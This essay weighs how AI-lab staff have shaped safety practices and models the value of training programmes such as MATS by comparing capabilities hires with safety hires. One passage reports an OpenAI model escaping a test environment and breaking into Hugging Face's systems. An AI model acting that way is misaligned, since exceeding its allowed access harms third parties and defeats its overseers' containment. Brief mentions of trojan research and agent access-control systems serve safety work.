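In 2021 seven senior employees left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Koehler links their departure to differences over safety. Dario Amodei had been vice president of research, and several of the others had helped to build GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. Their departure isn't known to have slowed OpenAI, but it created a competitor with different policies. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. Koehler thinks this led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. If so, people who had run capabilities research changed OpenAI's safety practices from outside, through a company that also speeds up AI development.

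The 2023 crisis at OpenAI shows how much power the whole staff can have. In November the nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him then left the board. The signatories came from every kind of team and included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. The board had barely explained its decision and a planned sale of employee shares was at risk, so signing didn't necessarily mean rejecting safety. But however many safety-minded staff there were, they did not stop their colleagues from defeating the only body that could overrule the chief executive.

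In spring 2024 several senior members of the superalignment team resigned, complaining of a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Departing staff had more success in ending OpenAI's use of financial pressure to make leavers sign agreements not to criticise it. Koehler records that OpenAI stopped this after a public outcry, and Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, was among those who exposed the practice. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. California gave such employees some legal protection in 2025, though many other people had campaigned for the law. The staff who had influence in 2024 worked mainly on safety and policy, and they won more freedom to speak but did not change how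 OpenAI built its models.

Twelve former OpenAI employees also filed a court brief in April 2025 opposing the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Unlike the attorneys general, the former employees couldn't block the plan, so their brief probably helped most by giving officials and campaigners an insider's account.

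80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, in public and in private, and obtained "meaningful clarifications and commitments" without resigning. It doesn't specify the commitments or the employees' teams, and it chose the example to encourage other staff to act. Resignations alone have often had no visible result. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026 and gave public warnings. Both companies continued to release stronger models.

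The *Pacing the Frontier* statement drew far more support. It appeared about a week after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but didn't ask their employers to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea.

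The statement's central term, "pacing", seems to have come from a safety employee. Jasmine Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on making the case that a model is safe, coined it, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in their October 2026 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They also counted 394 signatories from OpenAI, about 5% of the staff it planned to have by the end of the year. But much of the statement's weight came from the executives who signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still opposed the approach on the day the statement appeared, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

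In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its development, perhaps together with competitors. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) noted that this came days after Coxon's resignation. The resignation can't have started the change, because Altman had already suggested in July that the world might need to pace AI. According to 凤凰网科技's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026), that was a reversal, because in 2023 he had criticised a call for a pause for lacking technical detail. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) noted that OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pressure from staff may have contributed, but the break-in at Hugging Face and the shortage of computing power made a slowdown easier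 to accept.

A few weeks later OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR during the investigation of the break-in. Balesni believed the company had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI" (AFP, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The researchers deny leaking to the press and say they followed the rules in force at the time, some of which OpenAI was still writing.

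Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way the dismissals show how exposed safety staff are when their work requires sharing information outside the company. Korbak and colleagues feared that people they used to work with would now be afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned shortly before. He published an essay in *The Atlantic* criticising the company's reliance on trial and error, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

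Anthropic's management made the clearest change to a training schedule, a six-week delay in November. Amodei had also signed the July statement, so his staff's views may have influenced the decision, but nobody has shown that they did.

Employees in other dangerous industries have had similar trouble. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers and managers came to treat damage to the boosters' seals as normal because earlier flights had returned safely. This resembles value drift, except that the whole group's idea of acceptable risk changed. More encouragingly, the legal scholar Alison Morantz found in 2013 that unionised American coal mines had fewer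 serious injuries and deaths than non-union ones. A union can back a miner who refuses dangerous work, but most researchers at AI companies would have to refuse alone.

### Whether to take the job

Koehler thinks safety research, information security and some policy jobs at frontier companies may be among the best available for reducing AI risk, even if the company as a whole does harm. Koehler recommends avoiding most other jobs there, including research to make models more powerful, unless a person trusts the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about the company. This advice is stricter than in 2023, when 80,000 Hours thought many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good.

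Ellen thinks safety-minded people should refuse all of these jobs, and that organisations like 80,000 Hours should tell them to. One person refusing changes little, but if a whole community refused, the public would see that people who understand the technology consider the work unacceptable. Expert 3 said of capabilities work that each conscientious person who takes such a job weakens the signal others send by refusing. The usual reply is that the companies would carry on with staff who care less about the risks. This reply is strong for safety jobs, because a boycott would remove the people who test and monitor the models. It is weaker for capabilities jobs, where a boycott would do little harm to safety research and might slow the companies slightly.

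Carlsmith accepts that someone can do good inside a company that does harm. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, because it can set an example to the industry and share evidence of danger, but he is less sure of this than he would like. He concedes that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's safety talent and that his move there adds to the problem. An alumnus who worries about safety probably changes less by joining Anthropic than by joining a company with few such employees.

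His own terms of employment were unusually good. His job is to shape how Claude behaves, and before joining he agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI, needing approval only for writing about his own work there. He had also published his views for years, so readers can see whether those views change. A fellow going straight from a training programme to a pretraining team has neither the public record nor the bargaining power, and would spend most of their time making models more capable.

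## Weighing capabilities hires against safety hires

At the exchange rates that people at MATS have suggested, alumni in capabilities jobs cancel less than 3% of the good that alumni in safety jobs do, provided the programme caused the same share of both kinds of hire. Most of the other rates that a funder can work out from the speed-up estimates give a similar answer. The result depends far more on how many of the safety hires the programme caused, and on the small chance that the programme produces the founder of a new AI company.

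### The published rates

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, thought that one additional median MATS scholar (now called a fellow) working on safety would offset 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers. Kidd also thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers. At the low end of that 5-to-10 range, five capabilities researchers would cancel out one scholar working on safety.

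Kidd's reasons were that most capabilities research was pointless and that safety still had more easy problems waiting for someone to solve them.

In the 2026 comment that gave the 8 to 1 ratio of alumni, the MATS commenter also gave a new exchange rate, closer to 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, though 10 "isn't crazy". The commenter was probably Kidd, because "I now think" reads like a revision of the 2023 figure, but the wording alone doesn't prove it. The commenter didn't explain the change. One possible reason is that the frontier companies have hired so many people since 2023 that each new hire makes less difference.

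Bergal's reply in the same discussion gave no rate, and neither did the critics, so both figures come from MATS itself.

The alumni whom funders worry about are on pretraining teams, whose work does bring dangerous AI closer. If the rate of 5 to 10 is already based on the assumption that four out of five capabilities researchers have no such effect, the rate for those who do would be only 1 to 2.

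Safety work needs a similar discount. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thought that most current alignment work, like most work in any field, is useless, and that people concerned about AI do more good by helping others understand what is happening. If so, the exchange rate for a typical alignment researcher is lower than Kidd's, and the rate for a good writer or policy adviser could be higher.

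### The argument from ratios

A reader of Bergal's essay defended the programmes with a hypothetical example. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 people to each group, the totals would be 10,500 and 1,500. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would improve from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the alumni went into capabilities, a share the reader considered very pessimistic.

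This argument implies its own exchange rate. Adding 5,000 people to capabilities and 500 to safety would leave the ratio at 10 to 1, so if only the ratio matters, 10 capabilities hires cancel out one safety hire. By the same reasoning, the report's rough figures of 10,000 researchers at frontier companies and 2,000 people in safety give a rate of 5 to 1.

But the ratio determines the risk only if the pace of AI progress makes no difference. Adding those 5,000 capabilities and 500 safety researchers would expand the capabilities workforce by 50%. If 1% more researchers make progress 0.3% faster, AI would advance about 13% faster, and two years of remaining time would shrink to just over 21 months. Total safety work would still rise by about a third, because there would be 1,500 safety researchers instead of 1,000.

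Whether that is an improvement depends on what kind of work reduces risk. If safety research divides easily among many people, the world is better off, though the ratio hasn't changed. If it has to happen in sequence, as Expert 3 in the 80,000 Hours survey thought some of it does, the extra people can't make up for nearly three lost months. They also can't make up for that lost time if reducing risk depends on a treaty that takes two years to negotiate.

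### A rate based on lost time

A better way to estimate the exchange rate is to calculate how much safety work each capabilities hire prevents. On the central estimate, an ordinary hire makes AI progress about 0.0015% faster, so everyone working on safety loses about 0.0015% of the time they have left. For 2,000 people, the combined loss is 3% of one person's work. An extra safety hire adds one person's work, so about 33 capabilities hires would cancel out one safety hire.

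The length of time remaining does not affect the result of this calculation, because a longer period increases the gain and the loss equally.

| Assumptions | Capabilities hires that cancel one safety hire |
|---|---|
| Lowest estimate of the speed-up | 700 |
| Central estimate | 33 |
| Central estimate, with diminishing returns in safety research | 10 |
| Highest estimate of the speed-up | 4 |
| Highest estimate, with diminishing returns in safety research | 1.3 |

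The rows with diminishing returns assume that in safety research, as in capabilities research, 1% more people produce only 0.3% more progress. An extra safety hire then adds 30% of an average person's work, and the rate falls from 33 to 10. If almost all useful safety work has to happen in sequence, the rate falls much further. On the central estimate of the speed-up, it reaches 1 when an extra hire adds only 3% of an average person's work.

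The central estimate of 0.3% has some support from an alignment researcher's rough guess, made in an online debate, that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by about 3%. The guess allowed for crowding and the need for computing power.

This calculation counts only lost research time. A funder who also values time for governments to act should use a lower rate, while one who expects great benefits from getting powerful AI sooner should use a higher one. Kidd's 5 to 10 and the later 100 are both within the range, so neither is unreasonable, but 100 is on the optimistic side. The rest of this section uses rates from 1 to 100.

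### The sum for 100 alumni

The effect of a programme, measured in safety hires, is:

net value = S × a − C × b ÷ R

S is the number of alumni in safety jobs and C is the number in capabilities jobs. After allowing for people who would otherwise have filled those jobs, a is the share of S that the programme added to the safety field, and b is the equivalent share of C for capabilities. If a is 0.5, for example, every two alumni in safety jobs represent one extra person in the field. R is the exchange rate between safety and capabilities hires.

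For 100 alumni, the 8 to 1 ratio suggests that 80 work in safety and 10 in capabilities. If the programme caused half of the hires in each group (a = b = 0.5), it added 40 people to safety and 5 to capabilities. If 5 capabilities hires cancel out one safety hire (R = 5), the net gain is 39 safety hires. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| Caused shares | R = 100 | R = 10 | R = 5 | R = 1 |
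|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 39.95 | 39.5 | 39 | 35 |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.2 | 15.98 | 15.8 | 15.6 | 14 |
| a = 0.1, b = 1 | 7.9 | 7 | 6 | −2 |

The middle row is closest to the evidence, although all the inputs used here are guesses. In the earlier example, the programme got credit for 30 of the 80 safety alumni. If each of those 30 adds half a job to the field, a is about 0.19. If the programme caused 30% of capabilities hires and each of those adds 0.6 jobs, b is 0.18.

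In the bottom row, the programme causes only 8 of the 80 safety hires but all 10 capabilities hires. It does more harm than good at R = 1 and breaks even at R = 1.25. This could happen if the fellows in safety had already settled on that career, while the others had no route into a frontier company until MATS gave them skills and a reference. That combination is unlikely because some alumni in capabilities already had the background to get such a job, so b is almost certainly below 1.

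A difference between the shares of safety and capabilities hires that the programme caused can therefore matter more than the exchange rate. In the top row, lowering R from 100 to 5 reduces the programme's net value by less than one safety hire. Moving from the top row to the bottom row reduces it by about 32 safety hires, almost entirely because the programme gets less credit for safety hires. Even if the programme caused all 10 capabilities jobs, at R = 5 it would break even by adding two people to safety.

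A programme has to do more than break even to justify a grant. MATS spends $39,000 per fellow on stipends and computing, so 100 fellows cost $3.9 million. At R = 10, that is about $250,000 per extra safety researcher in the middle row and $560,000 in the bottom one. A funder might reasonably refuse to pay $560,000 even though the programme would still do more good than harm.

A fellow who goes into capabilities has also taken a place that someone else could have used, a loss that the formula doesn't show separately. Under the middle row's assumptions, the average place produces 0.16 of a safety hire. At R = 10, the average capabilities alumnus cancels 0.02 of a safety hire, so the loss from the wasted place is eight times the harm from the capabilities work. In 2023, MATS itself raised the concern that applicants who wanted access to mentors at AI companies might displace people motivated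 by safety.

The formula leaves out safety researchers' accidental contributions to capabilities. The alignment researcher who guessed at the 3% speed-up also thought that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored such side effects, they would speed up AI by less than 1%. A safety researcher would then speed up AI by up to a third as much as a capabilities researcher. Because eight times as many MATS alumni work in safety as in capabilities, together they could speed up AI more than twice as much. With a and b at 0.2, including this effect could lower the net value from 15.8 to about 15.3 at R = 10, and from 14 to about 8.7 at R = 1.

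### When capabilities jobs count in a programme's favour

The capabilities term becomes a gain if a programme diverts more people from capabilities work than it pushes into it. In the earlier example, C is 10, and the programme pushed three people into capabilities work and diverted five from it into safety, a net reduction of two capabilities workers. If we ignore replacement, b is −0.2 and the formula adds 2 ÷ R safety hires, which is 2 at R = 1 and 0.2 at R = 10.

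The five diverted people also count among the safety hires. Each of them adds a person to safety and removes one from capabilities, so including them in both counts isn't double counting.

The term also becomes a gain if capabilities staff do more good than harm inside their companies. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, considered a similar trade when discussing a grant connected with OpenAI. A critic had argued that the grant could be strongly harmful even if it sped up the race to build advanced AI by only 0.001%. Greenblatt replied that this would be an "amazingly good trade" if it also made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but added that the answer depended heavily on the exact numbers and that the real speed-up was probably much larger.

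A speed-up of 0.001% is slightly less than the central estimate for one ordinary hire. No junior engineer will make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but much less would be enough. At R = 10, the engineer would need to add a tenth of a safety researcher's work, or about half a day a week. At R = 100, they would need to add 24 minutes a week, which they could do by answering a safety team's questions about the training code.

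If 100 capabilities hires cancel one safety hire (R = 100), an engineer in a capabilities job can offset the harm with a hundredth of a full-time safety researcher's work, so it is easy to argue that the job does good. This hardly affects the decision, though, because 10 such hires would cancel at most a tenth of one safety hire anyway. The argument would matter at R = 1, but the engineer would then have to add as much safety work as a full-time safety researcher. Few junior staff could do that, so a funder should leave the safety work done in capabilities jobs out of the sum unless an alumnus has a senior post or a specific plan.

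### How one founder could change the result

Kidd's rates compare median researchers, but a funder adding up the effects of a whole cohort needs averages, which can be very different from medians if a few people have most of the impact. A founder who brought powerful AI forward by three months would speed it up as much as about 8,200 ordinary hires. The table shows how many safety hires such a founder would cancel out, and how likely the programme would have to be to cause one before the expected harm matched the good from 100 alumni. It uses the middle row of the earlier table, with a and b at 0.2.

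| Exchange rate | Safety hires that one founder cancels | Chance per 100 alumni at which the programme breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 820 | 1 in 52 |
| 5 | 1,640 | 1 in 105 |
| 1 | 8,200 | 1 in 586 |

At R = 100, a funder can ignore the risk of producing such a founder, because nobody thinks a fifth of training cohorts will lead to a new frontier company. At R = 5, the programme breaks even if about one alumnus in 10,000 becomes such a founder because of it. A rate that low is hard to rule out from the careers of a few hundred people. A funder who fears faster AI progress should therefore worry more about which companies alumni start than about how many join a pretraining team.

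Founders can also add a lot of value. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed its research agenda and found its first staff. Suppose an organisation like Apollo creates 30 safety jobs, and half the people hired would otherwise have worked outside the field. Those 15 extra safety researchers would add almost as much value as 100 ordinary alumni add on net in the middle row.

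However, MATS can't claim all the credit for Apollo. Hobbhahn also named a personal grant, encouragement from people in the field, and the donors who provided Apollo's initial funding, and each of these may have been necessary. If every funder counts Apollo as entirely its own achievement, their totals will include it several times, and blame for a harmful company can be counted several times in the same way.

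If the field is short of ideas, *AI safety undervalues founders* recommends a "hits-based approach", which means backing many projects in the hope that a few succeed spectacularly. A funder who justifies a programme by its rare successes also has to allow for rare disasters. Bergal's essay does this for the wider movement, counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud in the US, among the "substantial negatives". Bergal still judges the total effect to be very positive, but doesn't quantify the positives or the negatives.

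### An earlier model that left out the harm

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a much more detailed model of programmes for students. The model explicitly estimates a programme's effect by comparing each participant's expected career with and without it, but it doesn't subtract anything for capabilities work.

The model measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. Each is a year of full-time work, starting now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models hard to fool with deliberately altered inputs. The model gives more weight to abler people and more relevant topics, and less to later research, students, and people who may leave AI.

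The simplest example in the model is a $200,000 programme for 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, starting two years from now. Without the programme, they would do research irrelevant to safety. The expected benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58, or 11.6 research years. After making the other adjustments, the Center got these results for real programmes and one hypothetical comparison.

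| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, 10 days for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

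The Center described most of the inputs as second-hand guesses made after brief thought, and warned readers not to treat the results as a verdict. None of the programmes closely resembles MATS, whose fellows are usually older and already doing research.

The model gives topics with little relevance to safety a weight of zero, so a participant who ends up on a pretraining team counts the same as one who studies something harmless. It accounts for students who drift away from safety after a doctorate, but as a lost benefit, never as a harm.

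A funder can account for the harm from capabilities research by giving it a weight of −1/R. In the example with 10 undergraduates, suppose a tenth of their research after the programme is capabilities work. At R = 10, the benefit falls from 11.6 research years to about 10.3. Most of that reduction comes from the lost safety research, and only about 0.1 research years comes from the harm done by capabilities work. At R = 1, the benefit falls to about 9.3.

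The weight of zero can also make a programme look worse than it is. If all 10 students would have gone into capabilities research without the programme, and all of their research is now on safety, the benefit at R = 10 rises from 11.6 research years to about 12.8. The zero weight leaves this gain out of the published model, along with the harm.

Timing has become a bigger problem since 2023. The model follows careers for up to 60 years and treats research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, so work done eight years from now counts for about a sixth as much as work done today. If AI replaces the best human researchers in 2027, that later work may have no value, but capabilities hires who start immediately would still have their full effect on the pace of AI. Bergal agreed that forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon weaken the case for working with school pupils, but said that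 many other people start doing useful work within a year of getting involved.

The weights for different safety topics affect the results most. The Center thought that plausible views about them could change a programme's benefit by a factor of 1,000, while Kidd's exchange rates differ by a factor of 20. The Center itself rates research on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, as 10 times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. If that is right, it takes 10 times as many capabilities hires to offset one person working on trojans as one working on adversarial robustness. A funder may therefore learn more by asking which problems the safety alumni work on than by making a single exchange rate more precise.

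## What programmes do to keep alumni in safety work

A training programme can influence where its alumni later work through whom it admits, what it teaches and which employers it introduces them to, but it can't tell them which jobs to take. MATS described several safeguards of this kind in 2023 and has since loosened some of them. Nobody has shown that any of these safeguards keeps alumni out of capabilities jobs.

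Strict safeguards can also turn away good safety researchers. Suppose a tougher admissions test keeps five people per 100 out of capabilities jobs. If each of those jobs adds 0.2 of a person to capabilities work, and 10 capabilities hires cancel one safety hire, the benefit equals 0.1 safety hires. An alumnus in safety adds 0.2 of a safety hire, so losing one would outweigh that benefit. If the five places go to people who then work in safety, the benefit rises to 1.1 safety hires. Funders should want a test that merely keeps the wrong people out only if they think a capabilities hire does nearly as much harm as a safety hire does good.

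### Advertising, reading and pay

In 2023 MATS found applicants mainly through AI safety channels, but it now recruits much more widely. MATS (2026) sent the same notice advertising its autumn fellowship to mailing lists for mathematicians and for language-technology researchers. For winter 2027, it wanted talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook", including technical researchers who had never worked in machine learning.

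Newcomers have probably thought less about AI risk than regular readers of a safety forum, so more of them may end up in capabilities. But fewer of them would have found safety work unaided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 fellows from the safety community produce 80 alumni in safety and 10 in capabilities, each adding 0.2 of a person to their field. Another 100 fellows from outside produce only 60 in safety and 20 in capabilities, but each adds 0.4. If 10 capabilities hires cancel out one safety hire, the outsiders are worth 23.2 safety hires and the insiders 15.8. Even if each capabilities hire cancels out a whole safety hire, the outsiders are worth 16 and the insiders 14. Wider advertising can therefore be worthwhile even if it doubles the number of capabilities hires.

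MATS has relaxed its reading requirement. In 2023, fellows needed to know the material in AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. For summer 2025, MATS expected anyone admitted without that background to finish the course before training began. Applicants for winter 2027 need no prior AI safety experience, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. In its advice to applicants, MATS still expects them to know the main accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and asks for commitment to the field, "not just a general career in AI".

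The MATS application was once a deliberate barrier too, with difficult questions about AI safety. MATS shortened it for summer 2026, when most people finished in an hour or two. The winter 2027 application took longer, with two essays of 200 to 600 words and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants for experimental research who got far enough then took a coding test of three to five hours, so most of the testing time was spent on ability.

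MATS still pays less than the companies. Its stipend rises to $1,600 a week in January 2027, plus housing, while Anthropic pays $3,850 a week on its own fellowship, a difference of $27,000 over 12 weeks. That may put off someone who wants money now, but probably not someone who sees MATS as a way into a frontier company, where a salary of $550,000 would make up the difference in less than three weeks.

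### Testing motivation

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. Mentors later ranked the applicants they wanted to work with. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth of applicants were ranked by at least one mentor, compared with 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth. The number of kinds of safety activity an applicant had taken part in barely predicted whether a mentor would rank them.

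MATS concluded that the ranking question was an effective screen that took little effort, but the analysis covers only who gets chosen, not what jobs they take afterwards. A high score also shows agreement with MATS's view of the risks, and an applicant can learn that view from a few hours of reading.

Mentors' ratings during the programme don't measure motivation much better. Mentors score fellows on commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety, technical skill and research execution. MATS found that the four scores mostly rise and fall together, and suspected a halo effect, in which a good impression of a fellow's research raises all their scores. A talented engineer with little interest in safety could therefore score highly on commitment.

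MATS could learn more by looking up the later jobs of people it has already scored. MATS says reviewers scored applicants' safety motivation for the summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts. Suppose 5% of the more motivated half of fellows and 15% of the less motivated half go into capabilities. By the same statistical standards as before, a study would need 141 fellows in each half to detect this difference, which is less than a year's intake at the current rate. The real difference among fellows may be smaller, because mentors have already turned down many of the least motivated applicants.

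Some people connected with MATS already want stricter selection for commitment to safety. The analysis mentions a memo in which Chris Ackerman calls for this, and MATS included the question in its planning for autumn 2026.

### The 2025 argument about what fellows understand

In November 2025 Simon Lermen, a former fellow in two MATS cohorts, started an online discussion about the programme's recruitment. He quoted Oliver Habryka's claim that by the end of the programme half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Lermen thought this was "somewhat true". A few fellows in the summer 2025 cohort seemed never to have considered the question, although he believed most were very concerned.

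A MATS representative, citing personal experience, called Habryka's claim incorrect. The representative added that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and only 4.3% in summer 2025, and that fellows' technical ability had kept improving. A critic answered that the falling acceptance rate was part of the problem. As AI jobs become more prestigious and better paid, more people apply to advance their careers, and a programme can reject most of them and still admit those who are best at looking suitable. The critic is right that the acceptance rate doesn't measure motives. But nobody had tested the fellows' understanding, so both sides were relying on their impressions of the people they happened to have met.

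Lermen proposed giving applicants a short test without access to the internet or AI. They would explain, for example, why training by trial and reward might lead an AI system to seek power, and why humanity might get only one chance to align a system more capable than people, or they could summarise the views of a leading thinker in the field. Lermen also wanted MATS to state bluntly on its website that AI could kill everyone, which might discourage people who mainly wanted a line on their CV.

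The main objection was that the field needs skill more than motivation. One participant argued that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that the work increasingly requires complicated engineering. They added that curiosity or pride in good work can lead someone to build useful tools for alignment research even if they don't believe that AI threatens humanity. A critic replied that building more powerful AI satisfies both motives more easily. Because MATS has no control over people after they leave, the critic called selecting for and encouraging the right motivation "by far the best steering tool we have".

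The critic has the better argument on the narrow question of capabilities jobs. A curious engineer with no particular worry about AI has little reason to turn down a pretraining team that offers harder problems and more money. The defender of skill partly agreed, saying it would be bad if fellows did good safety research and then went to work on capabilities at OpenAI. They also came to think that mentors might care too much about finishing the current project, and that MATS should also look for people who would reduce risk over the long term. MATS had about 18 applicants for every offer in summer 2026, so it has some room to select for both skill and commitment.

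The defender still thought applicants could easily game Lermen's questions. They probably could, but another participant argued that people who really understood the arguments would be much less likely to take a capabilities job at OpenAI. If so, applicants who learn the arguments only to pass may still be affected by them, whereas rehearsing a statement of commitment teaches them nothing useful. Understanding the arguments doesn't guarantee that someone will avoid capabilities work, though, since Anthropic's founders knew them well and started a frontier AI company.

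Programmes can also teach the arguments after admission. MATS said it had often tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but that fellows were less interested in them than in seminars. One participant blamed the competition for extension funding, which encourages fellows to spend time on research they can show. In 2023 MATS made fellows write a research plan that named the danger they were addressing and explained how their project would help. Fellows still write a research plan midway through the programme, and a funder could ask whether it must still cover both points.

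### Mentors and introductions to employers

A mentor can affect a fellow's next job more than any reading list. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 trusted having worked with a candidate, or a recommendation from a respected colleague, more than credentials, interviews or publications. A fellow whose mentor works at a frontier company therefore leaves the programme with the kind of reference most useful for getting a job there.

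MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes one such arrangement, with 18 prospective mentors from OpenAI. Fellows must have a "genuine interest in AI safety" as well as strong research ability. The projects are mostly plain safety research, but some would also improve a product. In one, fellows build a system that approves or refuses a coding agent's requests for wider access. This makes the agent safer and lets customers leave it working alone for longer.

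A programme can limit the risk by choosing which part of a company its fellows meet. In 2024 MATS arranged a visit to Google DeepMind's London office, where fellows talked to safety researchers and pitched their projects. At a general recruitment fair, they could have met the pretraining team just as easily.

The interviews also provide some evidence that alumni who take an ordinary engineering job can move to safety later. Frontier companies distinguish between researching new safety methods and building those methods into products, and they fill the second kind of job largely with engineers they already employ. The interviews don't show how many engineers make this move, and some alumni may lose interest in safety as their values drift.

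### Fellowships run by the companies

Anthropic's fellowship began as a route into safety research and now leads to other parts of the company too. For cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic wanted applicants "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" and offered only safety topics. It ran a separate programme for security.

By the middle of the year, Anthropic had expanded the fellowship to five subjects, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems. Applicants now had to be motivated by making AI "safe and beneficial for society as a whole", which nearly anyone could claim. Fellows in reinforcement learning might build training environments to improve Claude's capabilities, although some reinforcement learning projects concerned safety. Anthropic considered every candidate for all five subjects by default, so someone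 who applied to study deceptive models could be offered work on making Claude more capable.

Anthropic itself called some of these projects "capabilities-focused" and said it was working to separate the applications. It seems to have made progress, since WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a separate advertisement for the January 2027 cohort. But USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a university notice for engineering graduates, lists the safety and capabilities subjects together, so a student with little preference between them could end up in either.

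More than 200 people have taken part in the programme since early 2025, and Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety. This is good evidence that a company fellowship can supply a safety team quickly. We can't tell from this figure how many fellows joined other teams or how many of the safety hires later moved, but Anthropic could work out both from its staff records.

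OpenAI keeps its fellows more separate from the rest of the company. Its first cohort, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, works only on safety. OpenAI gives these fellows mentors and a stipend but no access to its internal systems. It selects them mainly for research ability, judgment and execution. Fellows still get to know OpenAI staff who can recommend them for a job, but they have less chance to learn how the company trains its models.

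Donors don't pay for company fellowship stipends, so they bear less responsibility for what the fellows do next. These fellowships still affect the case for donor-funded programmes, because they give applicants another route into AI companies. Someone who doesn't get into MATS may now join Anthropic through its own fellowship a few months later. MATS therefore deserves less credit for alumni who join Anthropic's safety team, and less blame for those who join its capabilities teams.

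### Following alumni afterwards

Programmes won't know whether their safeguards work until they track where alumni go. MATS now reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but doesn't break down the other 25%. Its 2025 survey doesn't fill this gap, because its categories overlap and don't separate safety jobs from capabilities jobs at the same company. MATS lists between 50% and 100% of respondents from each cohort under frontier companies, with nearly all of them under AI safety organisations as well.

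A funder that asks what jobs alumni hold at fixed dates should also ask for their motivation scores at entry, to compare the two. Regular contact might also keep some people in the field. A programme that knows when an alumnus's research grant is about to end can tell them about safety jobs before they look elsewhere.

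## How funders have used these judgments in grant decisions

Several funders have acknowledged in writing that people they pay to train might go into capabilities work. But there is no clear public case in which this worry led one of them to refuse a training grant, reduce it or impose a binding condition. The nearest thing to a refusal came from a private donor, who told the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 that a gift of $300,000 to $400,000 was on hold because of the theory that AI safety is a front for advancing capabilities.

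### Two ways to judge a programme

In March 2026, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving replied to readers of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the gain in safety talent should far exceed any acceleration of AI capabilities. She was giving her personal view of capacity-building as a whole. Neither the essay nor her reply discusses a particular grant, so we can't tell from them whether the risk of acceleration ever affected a grant decision.

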